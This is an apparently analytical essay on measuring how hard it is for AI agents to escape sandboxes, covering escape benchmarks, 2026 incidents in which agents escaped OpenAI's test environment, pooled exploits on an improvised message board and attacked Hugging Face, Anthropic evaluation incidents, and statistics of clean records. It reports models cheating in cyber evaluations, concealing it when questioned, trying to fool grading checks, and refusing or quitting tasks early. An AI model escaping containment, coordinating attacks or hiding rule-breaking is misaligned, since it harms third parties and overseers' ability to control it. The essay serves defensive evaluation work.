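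Using an unplanned exit did not break the rules of this game, but models also take routes that the rules forbid. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI reported in July that every model it tested had sometimes cheated in its cybersecurity evaluations. AISI defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it. An evaluator who assumes that an agent will attack only the designated target may therefore test a different boundary from the one the agent attacks.

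### Ability and willingness

A low score can mean that a model could not escape or that it stopped trying. Marchand and colleagues examined one run for most combinations of model and task in the March results. GPT-5.2 refused three of the 18 tasks within its first five messages. In 92% of its failed runs, it stopped issuing commands before using up its budget, whereas Claude models never stopped early.

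GPT-5.2 scored 27% overall, compared with about 50% for the older GPT-5. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its ability to act as an agent, but say the cause is hard to identify. Early stops may also explain the low score, since nearly half of GPT-5.2's runs contained at least one message that looked like a refusal. It might have scored much higher if it had kept going. Refusals are poor protection for an operator, because the same model might not refuse if the request were worded differently or if the escape looked like an ordinary step in a task.

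GPT-5.5 also used refusal language in about 36% of its runs, but mostly after it had broken its sandbox and could no longer succeed, so this had no effect on its score. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed to have escaped in 70% of its failures and submitted an average of 12 wrong flags per run. The benchmark's design handles such false claims well, because a model succeeds only if it produces the text from the file.

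The scores may also understate ability because the agents were simple. The researchers expect that long-term memory, web search or better planning tools could improve them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite a study in which researchers spent less than $36 on computing to improve an agent's results on another hacking benchmark by more than 40% in relative terms. Five runs per task is also a small sample, since a model with a true success rate of 40% would fail all five about 8% of the time.

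Some conditions favored the agents, however. They started with a command line and instructions to look for a way out, and there was little monitoring. A production system might detect an agent after its first suspicious command, and a kernel crash would be hard to miss. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against reading the scores as the likelihood of a full break-in on a defended system. They also acknowledge that 18 tasks can't cover every way of setting up containers.

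Anthropic has separately tested whether more recent models would try to leave a sandbox without being told to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives models routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, Siren has 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, and a hardened outer layer keeps the models away from real systems. The tasks may include hints to search widely or hurry, but never a request or permission to leave.

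Recent Claude models reached outside the boundary, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of cases. The evaluation separately counts how often a model then used what it found without a reasonable basis for thinking this was allowed. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in 0.6% to 1.6%. The newer models misuse outside resources much less often, but they still frequently cross a weak boundary, or try to, when there is something useful on the other side.

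A few lines of instructions also changed the models' behavior. When the instructions described the sandbox and its limits, and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%. An operator who counted escapes before and after adding those instructions would see far fewer, although the sandbox would be no harder to escape. Siren's sandboxes include gVisor and virtual machines as well as ordinary containers, but Anthropic weakened all of them on purpose, so the results can't show which would be hardest to escape when properly built.

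## Real escapes in 2026: OpenAI's evaluation environment

SandboxEscapeBench and Siren used deliberately weakened sandboxes. In 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped from an environment that the company had tried to seal, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

### From a package service to Hugging Face

OpenAI ran agents' code in containers for both training and testing. Settings varied, but many runs had no internet access, and OpenAI usually meant to keep agents in different runs apart. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internal service that fetched software packages from the internet for them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives these main dates.

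| Date in 2026 | What agents reached | How |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Each other | Notes left in Artifactory, with access they already had |
| 26 May | The internet | A flaw in Artifactory; other agents used a web cache |
| 26 June | Administrator rights in Artifactory | A new flaw |
| 8 July | The internet again, after a rebuild | Another new flaw |
| 9 July | The virtual machine around a container | OpenAI doesn't say |
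| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's internal systems | Login keys exposed online, and new flaws |
| 19 July | The machine underneath Artifactory | A published kernel flaw |

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) dates the agents' search for a way out to around April and calls Artifactory their only permitted route to the network. Both claims are slightly off. OpenAI's earliest entry, for 20 April, records only that agents wrote a file to Artifactory. The first attempt to get outside came on 8 May, during a training run, and failed. Some runs also had a web cache, which gave agents internet content under central controls.

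OpenAI had several warnings. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call said the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed it. It began stopping the test runs on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first exit. A measure of how hard it is to escape doesn't include how long the operator takes to notice.

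### One layer and the whole boundary

On 26 May, agents reached the internet without, as far as OpenAI reports, leaving their containers. On 9 July, two agents took control of the virtual machines around their containers. One of them then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent got out through Artifactory instead. Breaking out of the container was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching the internet, and scoring the strength of the container or the virtual machine would not have shown whether agents could reach it.

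A boundary usually has several routes out, each with one or more obstacles. If an attacker must pass all the obstacles on a route, then roughly

cost of escape = the cost of all the obstacles on the cheapest route.

Suppose it costs $250,000 to break out of a virtual machine and another $50,000 to get past the network controls behind it, but only $2,000 to find and use a flaw in the package service. Escaping the boundary then costs $2,000. Making the virtual machine twice as strong would not change that, but removing the package service would raise the cost to $300,000. The formula holds only if the attacker knows which route is cheapest. A single agent may not know, but many agents trying different routes will probably find out.

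After the incident, OpenAI required microVMs for these workloads, removed Artifactory from the environment and at first blocked all outbound traffic. The microVMs should make a break like the one on 9 July harder, but they would not have closed the route through Artifactory.

Most of the usual measures would have missed this route because they cover other software. Counts of kernel CVEs, Google's reward for escaping KVM and the amount of host kernel code an agent can reach all leave out a package service elsewhere on the network. A count of Artifactory's published vulnerabilities would have been more relevant, but it would have omitted at least four flaws that agents were the first to exploit between 26 June and 13 July. A curve fitted to Artifactory's earlier CVEs would have reflected how hard people had searched for flaws in it before OpenAI's agents had a reason to look.

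### Agents that pool their work

OpenAI invited METR, a group that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behavior during the attack. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must turn a specified vulnerability into a working exploit. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them made contact on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

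One agent found working login keys and later a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. Another reproduced the method and posted it, after which hundreds of agents switched to the attack. A third then ran its own commands on the servers. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run.

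An estimate of one agent's chance of escape would have missed this. The usual formula for many attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assumes each attempt starts from nothing. In an invented example, escape takes three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one. A lone agent has a one in a million chance of making all three. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one escapes is about 0.12%. If they share everything they find, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery, and the chance rises to 99.998%.

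Real cooperation was less efficient. Agents sometimes disrupted each other's work, and METR found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a check on how they had solved their tasks, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that the effort did not improve their scores.

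The chance that an agent looks for a way out also depends on its task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. An operator who estimated *p* from solvable tasks and ordinary budgets would probably have greatly underestimated it.

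### Old ratings and new repairs

On 19 July, agents adapted a published exploit for a recent kernel flaw and took over the machine that Artifactory ran on. This was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. The flaw was public by 1 July, the date of Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026), and Red Hat released its first fix the next day. OpenAI brought the rebuilt Artifactory online on 6 July.

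A rating from the day OpenAI first installed the system could not have included this flaw, but checking the system again against the published CVEs during the rebuild might have caught it. Green criticizes OpenAI for leaving a "weeks-old" flaw in place. By Red Hat's dates, the flaw was five days old at the rebuild and 18 days old when the agents used it. OpenAI doesn't say which version of Linux it ran, and a ready-made fix for that version may not have existed on 6 July.

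SandboxEscapeBench would have been a useful warning here, because Claude Mythos Preview could already exploit most of the documented flaws that the benchmark tests. Although that model came from a different developer, the result was reason enough to expect that a capable agent would use a published kernel exploit within days.

The rebuild also shows how briefly a good test result can hold. OpenAI had blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator rights, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new Artifactory failed. About 35 hours later, agents were on the internet again through another flaw. A test of only the repaired route would have correctly shown that the repair worked, but it would have missed the other flaw.

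### Exits that needed no new flaw

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations in six of those runs. The six runs formed three incidents, all involving a test environment from an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but the environment was connected because of a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. In four of the runs, the name of the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack matched a real company's web address.

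Anthropic says the models never deliberately tried to escape and mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. They still reached systems that Anthropic meant to keep from them, which is what matters to an operator. The container's strength made no difference because the network path was open. Checking every internet connection before the tests began could have revealed the problem, as Anthropic acknowledges, but such a check would not reveal an unknown flaw in a package service.

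Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident at AISI in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so it broke the rules without leaving an isolation layer. Green mentions an OpenAI agent that used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach a remote chatbot in September. He also mentions attacks on websites by Google's Gemini, and the newsletter Risky Bulletin adds a case at Meta.

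If the attack on Hugging Face counts as one exit and Anthropic's three incidents count as three, one exit in four needed a new flaw. If each agent counts separately, the share is about 99%, because some 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's incidents involved only six runs. Four cases are too few for either figure to be a good guide to the next exit, but they do show that an operator has to look for open paths as well as software flaws.

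### When a crash counts as an escape

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an August test in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine at three successive patch levels: before updates, after the Linux distribution's latest kernel update, and after a researcher rebuilt QEMU and related components from the newest source code. The last attack took about 12 hours and combined three zero-days with a flaw that the kernel's developers had already fixed. The fix had not reached the researcher's distribution because the developers had not recognized the flaw as a security problem.

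In the first of the three successes, the agent's attack locked up the host before the agent could read the file it had been told to read there, so the escape was incomplete. The researcher still counted it as a success, confident that a little more effort would have made the attack work. When the agent later locked up the host while attacking Firecracker, the researcher did not count that as an escape.

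The four tests therefore produced three escapes by the researcher's count, two if the agent has to complete the break-in, and four if any effect on the host counts as an escape. Someone comparing Firecracker with the ordinary virtual machine has to choose one of these definitions before counting. Google's kvmCTF avoids the problem by setting separate rewards for a crash and a full escape.

Firecracker looked harder to escape, but the test involved one agent on one machine. The researcher had also turned off some of the host's protections against processor flaws and started the agent outside the virtual machine, which an operator normally wouldn't do.

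### Runs that nobody counted

To calculate an escape rate from these incidents, we would need to know how many agents had the chance to escape. METR says OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but OpenAI withheld the exact number. About 6% of the agents joined the message board if there were 20,000, or about 1.2% if there were 100,000.

METR also could not compare the agents that joined with those that didn't. It examined about 1,300 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the message board. That was far too many to read by hand, so METR relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the first exit in May and the kernel attack on 19 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says it noted every removal that mattered to its conclusions.

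Anthropic did publish a total. Claude broke into a real organization in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This isn't the chance of escape either, because it leaves out any runs in which Claude reached the internet and did no harm. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the runs had an open path to the internet. If only 600 did, the rate among those would be one in 100.

The known incidents are probably not a representative sample. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only after Hugging Face had announced a break-in, and the two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. There may be other escapes that no victim reported and no developer looked for. According to The Decoder, METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and has documented dozens more itself. To calculate an escape rate, researchers would also need the companies to publish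 how many runs under the same conditions had no incident.

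## What a record of no escapes proves

For some isolation layers, the main evidence of strength is that no one has observed an escape. Edera sells a product that runs each container in its own small virtual machine. The company tested the product on SandboxEscapeBench's 18 scenarios and announced "Zero Escapes". It expects the escape rate for AI models to drop from about 50% to zero in a properly configured deployment.

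Edera reports that its product blocked 16 of the 18 scenarios and mitigated one. The remaining escape succeeded because the testers had given the container access to the host's file system, which let code inside read and change the host's files. Edera treats this as the operator's mistake and doesn't count it in its reported total of zero escapes. However, its count of 18 successful escapes from Docker includes several that also depend on an operator's mistake. Excluding such escapes would be reasonable if Edera did so for both products.

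The benchmark also tests the wrong things for this purpose, because Marchand and colleagues planted weaknesses meant for ordinary containers. Two of the scenarios attack runc, which Edera doesn't use, and others need an old Linux kernel. Edera's product is immune to these, but that was already clear from its design. Any flaws of its own are probably in the hypervisor, the software that keeps its virtual machines apart, or in the code that connects them to the host, and none of the 18 scenarios tests either one.

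Edera's other test is more relevant. Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 full privileges inside the product and documentation of the architecture, and staff answered the model's questions. The model searched for a way out for days and reported that nothing had worked. But this was a single search by a model that others have since overtaken, and Edera had an interest in the result. Edera itself says that such a boundary holds until the hypervisor has a zero-day.

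### How much a clean record rules out

If runs are independent and each has the same chance *p* of an escape, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually report the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true chance were any higher, a clean record would be rarer still.

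| Runs without an escape | 95% upper bound on the chance of escape per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

Edera's search with Opus 4.6 belongs in the first row. Edera's 14 live scenarios don't really belong in the second, because they were 14 different known attacks rather than repeated attempts by an agent. The third row matches the number of runs in a full SandboxEscapeBench test, with five runs of each task.

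A layer with a 1% chance of escape per run would still complete 90 runs without an escape 40% of the time. If the operator then ran 1,000 independent agents on it, the chance of at least one escape would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%. An operator who runs agents by the thousand needs a much lower rate, and showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If each run lasted 12 hours, like the longest attack in Trail of Bits' test, the full set would take 41 years on one machine or about 15 days on 1,000 machines. That is expensive but possible, so the number of runs is not the worst problem.

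### Runs that share a flaw

Runs of one model against one version of a layer are not independent, because they share the model's knowledge and blind spots, as well as any flaws in the layer.

Suppose there are 100 layers, and an agent escapes from each of them in 1% of runs. Now suppose instead that it always escapes from one layer and never from the other 99. The average escape rate is 1% in both cases. But if an operator picks a layer at random and runs 1,000 agents on it, the chance of at least one escape is nearly 100% in the first case and only 1% in the second.

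The second case looks much safer, but testing is also much less informative there. The first run on a layer shows everything there is to learn about it, so the next 89 add nothing. If the operator then installs an update or switches to a new model, the earlier runs may no longer apply. If the new combination has a flaw the agent can use, every machine with that setup becomes vulnerable at once. As evidence about next month's version, 90 runs on this month's version are closer to one observation than to 90. Real layers are presumably somewhere between the two cases, but a clean record doesn't show where.

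The chance of escape can also change suddenly once one agent succeeds. In 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries, and hundreds copied a method one of them had found. A rate of one in 10,000 might be a fair estimate of the chance that a given agent finds a way out on its own, but useless for predicting how many others will follow.

### Limits that engineers found in 1993

Aircraft control engineers had to think about clean records long before anyone ran AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait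 for the first failure to 114 years.

Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli give the example of a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as its programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

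Few operators need a sandbox to be as reliable as a flight computer, but Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut that might tempt sandbox operators. If several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote, the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together is the product of their individual chances of failure, which is very small. By the same reasoning, an operator might put a container with a 1% chance of escape inside a virtual machine with a 1% chance of escape and claim that the chance of escaping both is one in 10,000.

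The evidence from software is against independence. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Failures of isolation layers are probably correlated as well, because an agent skilled enough to break one layer is more likely than average to break the next.

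Testing two layers separately doesn't show how strong they are together. In Butler and Finelli's example, each of two software versions fails about once in 100,000 hours, so if their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they really fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures, and the tester would accept a failure rate 1,000 times too low. Measuring the layers' combined strength means testing them together, with as many runs as the claimed rate requires. Adding a second layer is still sensible, since it can only make a route through both harder, but multiplying the layers' separate failure rates doesn't measure how much harder.

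Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a person should believe after a period without failures. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derive

chance of no failure in the next *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*),

where *t*₀ is the number of clean hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, a system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Anyone who wants to claim more needs other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that a person who tests for 1,000 hours and ends up expecting a million must have more or less believed in the million at the start.

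A developer's good track record adds only limited confidence. If all of a team's previous *n* products met their target, the new product resembles them, and nothing else is known, the chance that the new one will meet its target is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%.

Repairs also make a record harder to interpret, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that running the repaired software for a long time seems to be the only way to gain high confidence in it. An operator who updates the kernel every week never has more than a week's record for the exact version in use. Most of the code stays the same, so the older record is still worth something, but there is no agreed way to decide how much.

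These calculations also assume that the test resembles later use. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Although an airline can ignore such a rare fault, an attacker who finds it can trigger it at will. Millions of hours of ordinary work without an escape are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of hours under attack.

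### Estimating what more testing would find

A test that finds no vulnerability still reveals a lot about a program, although so far we have considered only the fact that nothing happened. Some researchers have tried to use this extra information in fuzzing, in which a tool (the fuzzer) feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes and other errors.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed the statistics from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species, but the catch gives some idea of how many. If it includes a lot of species that turned up only once, the next insect has a good chance of belonging to a new one. In Böhme's version, each input is an insect and each behavior of the program, such as the path it takes through the code, is a species. The Good-Turing estimator then gives

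chance that the next input shows something new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f*₁ is the number of behaviors that appeared exactly once.

Suppose a fuzzer has tried a million inputs without a crash, and 50 behaviors appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input shows a new behavior is 50 in a million, or 0.005%. An input that triggers an undiscovered bug would count as new, so the residual risk, the chance that the next input exposes a bug, should be no higher than that.

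In this example the simpler formula for clean runs gives a tighter limit, about 0.0003%. Böhme's approach has the advantage of showing whether the search is still making progress. The search is unfinished while the fuzzer keeps reaching new code, but after a week of reaching nothing new, the fuzzer is unlikely to start finding bugs if it continues in the same way.

The estimate can be much too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the 100th input is the first to reach a large, seldom-used section. The number of pieces of code that only one input has reached rises from 4 to 1,021, and the formula gives a probability of 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. This happens because one input can reach many new pieces of code at once. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code no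 other input reached, which gives three in 100, or 3%. On real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the old one's.

The estimated risk can also be much too low, which is more dangerous. Many fuzzers learn by keeping inputs that reached new code and varying them, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the search. Böhme's first experiments, on six programs, suggested that the standard estimators still worked reasonably well under these conditions. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for fuzzers that don't learn substantially understate the risk. A tester who relied on them might have to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer to reach the safety level they had promised. Böhme and colleagues proposed corrections for fuzzers, but there is little reason to expect these to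 work for AI agents. An agent adapts far more than a fuzzer does, because it can read the source code and work out why its last attempt failed.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the search method used. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how quickly a method's returns diminish, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. With twice the computing power, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more power, so each additional bug might require twice as many machines as the last.

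They illustrate this with a company that finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then finds five serious bugs in a month on 2.5 million. Once it has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need about 250 million machines to find five more in a month. (Böhme and Falk didn't run extra machines. They rescaled the times in their data as if the fuzzer had been faster, and assumed that sharing the work cost nothing.)

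One of the better arguments for treating a clean record as evidence of strength is that a defender who spends heavily on a method until it stops producing results makes further attacks by that method very expensive. For that method, the record is therefore some evidence of an attacker's costs. The spending offers no such protection against a different method, as AISLE's search of curl showed.

### Herley's argument and the replies

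Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that larger samples can't remove the basic problem. People can see that a system is insecure when somebody breaks into it, but they can't observe that it is secure, because a break-in may not have happened yet. So nobody can refute a claim that a system is insecure, however long it survives. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but this didn't disprove the standard advice that such passwords are unsafe.

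The argument also implies that no observation can show that a defense is unnecessary. To refute the claim that an agent must run in a virtual machine to be secure, someone would have to produce a secure system without one, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. An escape can show only that a defense is insufficient. Herley concludes that defenses pile up, since new attacks can justify adding more and nothing can justify removing any.

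Softer claims, such as that a microVM is safer than a container, have the same weakness. A year without an escape from either doesn't refute the claim, because perhaps nobody tried to escape. Herley compares this to lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks.

Herley's argument applies to claims about an unlimited future, so it still leaves room for useful measurements. He says a claim becomes testable if it specifies a time limit or the conditions under which a difference should appear. No test can confirm that "this layer is secure", but enough escapes would refute the claim that "this model, with 100 million tokens, escapes from this version in fewer than 1% of runs". Escape resistance is also measured under specific conditions, so it is still worth measuring if those conditions are reported with the number.

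Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little agreement on what "scientific" would mean in security research. Spring, Moore and Pym, in *Practicing a Science of Security*, object to the broader complaint that the field isn't scientific. They argue that many such complaints depend on logical empiricism, a school of philosophy whose views later scholars have largely modified or rejected. They think security work already resembles other sciences, and that it would be more useful to ask why it produces unsatisfactory results. They may be right about the philosophy, but a clean record is ambiguous whether or not security research counts as a science.

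Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, has a more practical answer. He accepts that any sufficiently large system probably has exploitable flaws, and he compares security tools to a fishing net that will always let some fish through. He proposes looking for attacks that succeed despite a defense, repairing both the system and the method that missed the flaw, and then repeating the process. On this view, the value of a clean record depends on how serious the attempts to break the boundary were. Edera's days-long search is therefore better evidence than its 18 scenarios, and a search by a rival with a newer model would be better still.

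### What a formal proof covers

A mathematical proof avoids sampling. The best-known example is the proof for seL4, the microkernel that Biggs and colleagues compared with Linux. Böhme puts the proof at 200,000 lines. In 2013 researchers proved that seL4 protects confidentiality and integrity, meaning that a program running on it can't read or change data that the security policy puts off limits.

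The proof depends on that policy. If an operator writes one that lets an agent's program send data to a network service, the kernel will correctly allow it, and a flaw in the service may let the agent out. The proof covers only the kernel, so the drivers and other programs that run on top of seL4 need their own evidence.

It also depends on a description of the hardware. Four years after the confidentiality proof, researchers discovered Spectre, an attack on processors that save time by guessing which instructions will come next. The guesses cause small differences in timing, from which one program can infer another's secrets. The proof was correct, but its definition of confidentiality didn't include timing. Böhme points out that to restore the full guarantee, seL4's developers would have to describe every processor optimization that can leak secrets through timing, including future ones.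 Littlewood and Strigini had made the general point 20 years before that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ.

Some researchers now apply proofs to the software around AI agents. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a small framework that passes an AI model's chosen actions to the outside world. They assumed the model could choose any action and gave a computer-checked proof that the framework never carries out an action that breaks its policy.

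Moon and Varshney's result holds for any model, however capable, because the proof covers every action a model could choose. A clean record on any of the tests described so far applies only to the models that took part.

But the result assumes that the agent can affect the world only through the framework. Moon and Varshney call this "effect exclusivity", and their proof doesn't cover the sandbox, the operating system or the hardware. The assumption may be realistic for an agent that sends emails from a fixed menu of options. It is harder to justify for an agent that runs its own code, because the framework can check the command it hands over, but what the code then does depends on the layers underneath. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend using a sandbox as well.

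A proof can't easily be turned into a score for comparison with other layers. If it is correct, and it rules out every kind of escape that the operator cares about, then

chance of escape ≤ chance that at least one assumption is false.

The proof doesn't supply the number on the right. Before Spectre, few people would have thought to ask how likely it was that speculative execution could leak secrets, let alone estimate the probability. An operator also can't rank two verified layers with different assumptions from their proofs alone. The proof gives the operator a list of conditions, some much easier to check than others. Checking a policy for a network connection that shouldn't be there might take an afternoon, but nobody knows how to check for an undiscovered flaw like Spectre.

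## What a defensible measure would have to specify: lessons from safes and smart cards

Unlike a formal proof, a score for an isolation layer usually comes without a list of assumptions. People who certify safes and smart cards also have to rate resistance to deliberate attack, and their ratings describe the attacker as well as the result.

### Minutes of resistance for safes

The best-known American ratings for burglary safes come from UL (Underwriters Laboratories), whose testers attack a sample safe with a fixed set of tools for a fixed time. KL Security's *UL 687 Burglary Safe*, a page from a company that sells rated safes, lists the classes in UL's standard, which include these.

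| Class | Tools | Part under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Hand tools, drills, pressure devices | Door and front | 15 |
| TL-30 | The same, plus cutting wheels and power saws | Door and front | 30 |
| TL-30X6 | As for TL-30 | All six sides | 30 |
| TRTL-60X6 | As for TL-30, plus torches | All six sides | 60 |
| TXTL-60X6 | As for TL-30, plus torches and explosives | All six sides | 60 |

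The minutes are net working time. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the clock stops whenever the tool comes off the safe. Dean Safe, another seller, says it also stops while the testers replace a broken drill bit, so a 15-minute test can take much longer. The testers have the blueprints and may take the safe apart beforehand. A safe earns the TL-30 label if, in the time allowed, they can't open the door or cut a small opening through the door or front.

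However, sellers describe the TL-30 time limit in different ways. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* says two testers get 30 minutes of working time, while KL Security calls it a 30-man-minute test. Two people working together would use up 30 man-minutes in 15 minutes.

Customers can use these ratings without knowing much about safes. According to the DoD Lock Program's *Handy Matrix for Material Storage Requirements for Classified Information and AA&E*, a US military office that keeps between $7,500 and $50,000 in a burglary-resistant safe needs a TL-15 model, and one that keeps more needs a TL-30.

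Measuring delay in minutes is also useful because guards can compare it with the time they need to arrive. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Design to Resist Forced Entry* (2026) says that when a barrier deploys during a break-in, guards must regain control before the delay it provides runs out. An extra day or week of delay would probably have helped OpenAI very little, because the company took weeks to stop its test runs.

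The same guide credits one type of government storage container with 10 man-minutes of delay against attackers at one threat level and none against attackers at higher levels, so no single value describes the container's resistance to all of them.

In *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, Blaze (2004) considers the attack models for safes far more sophisticated than those in computer science. But he explains that the minutes in a safe's rating are neither a lower nor an upper bound on the time a burglar needs. A new tool could shorten the attack, while a burglar is unlikely to have conditions as good as the testers'. Opening a government container rated at zero minutes may still take an hour or more. Blaze regards the ratings as guidelines for comparing safes.

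They also cover only the attacks in the test. A TL-15 test covers the door, so it doesn't measure how well the safe resists a burglar who goes through the back. The lock is another gap. Blaze reports that most commercial safes have locks with only moderate resistance to manipulation, in which a skilled person infers the combination from the feel of the dial. A safe that resists power saws for half an hour might therefore open quietly for someone trained in manipulation. The military matrix therefore requires a high-grade lock as well as a rated safe.

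A lock can have far fewer usable combinations than its specification suggests. UL requires at least a million for the most common class of lock, but a lock may accept numbers slightly to either side of the right one, which makes many combinations equivalent. Manufacturers also advise customers to avoid combinations that look too regular. Blaze calculates that these two effects can leave as few as 22,330 choices.

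### Points for smart cards

Smart cards, such as bank cards and passports with chips, hold secret keys that an attacker may want to extract. Laboratories evaluate the cards under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, by estimating the "attack potential" that an attacker would need. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) sets out the scoring tables for the EU's certification scheme.

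Smart card evaluators score an attack by giving points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to samples, and equipment it requires. They also give points for the use of special test samples, such as cards with some protections switched off. More points mean a harder attack. Evaluators score each factor once for finding the attack and once for repeating it on another card with the first attacker's instructions, then add up all the points.

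*Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust* (Thiebeauld, 2015) works through an attack that extracts an encryption key from a secure chip. The 2025 tables still give the attack the same points.

| Factor | To find the attack | Points | To repeat it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month | 3 | Under a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
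| Knowledge of the product | Closely guarded | 6 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10 | 0 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized | 3 | Specialized | 4 |
| Sum | | 17 | | 9 |

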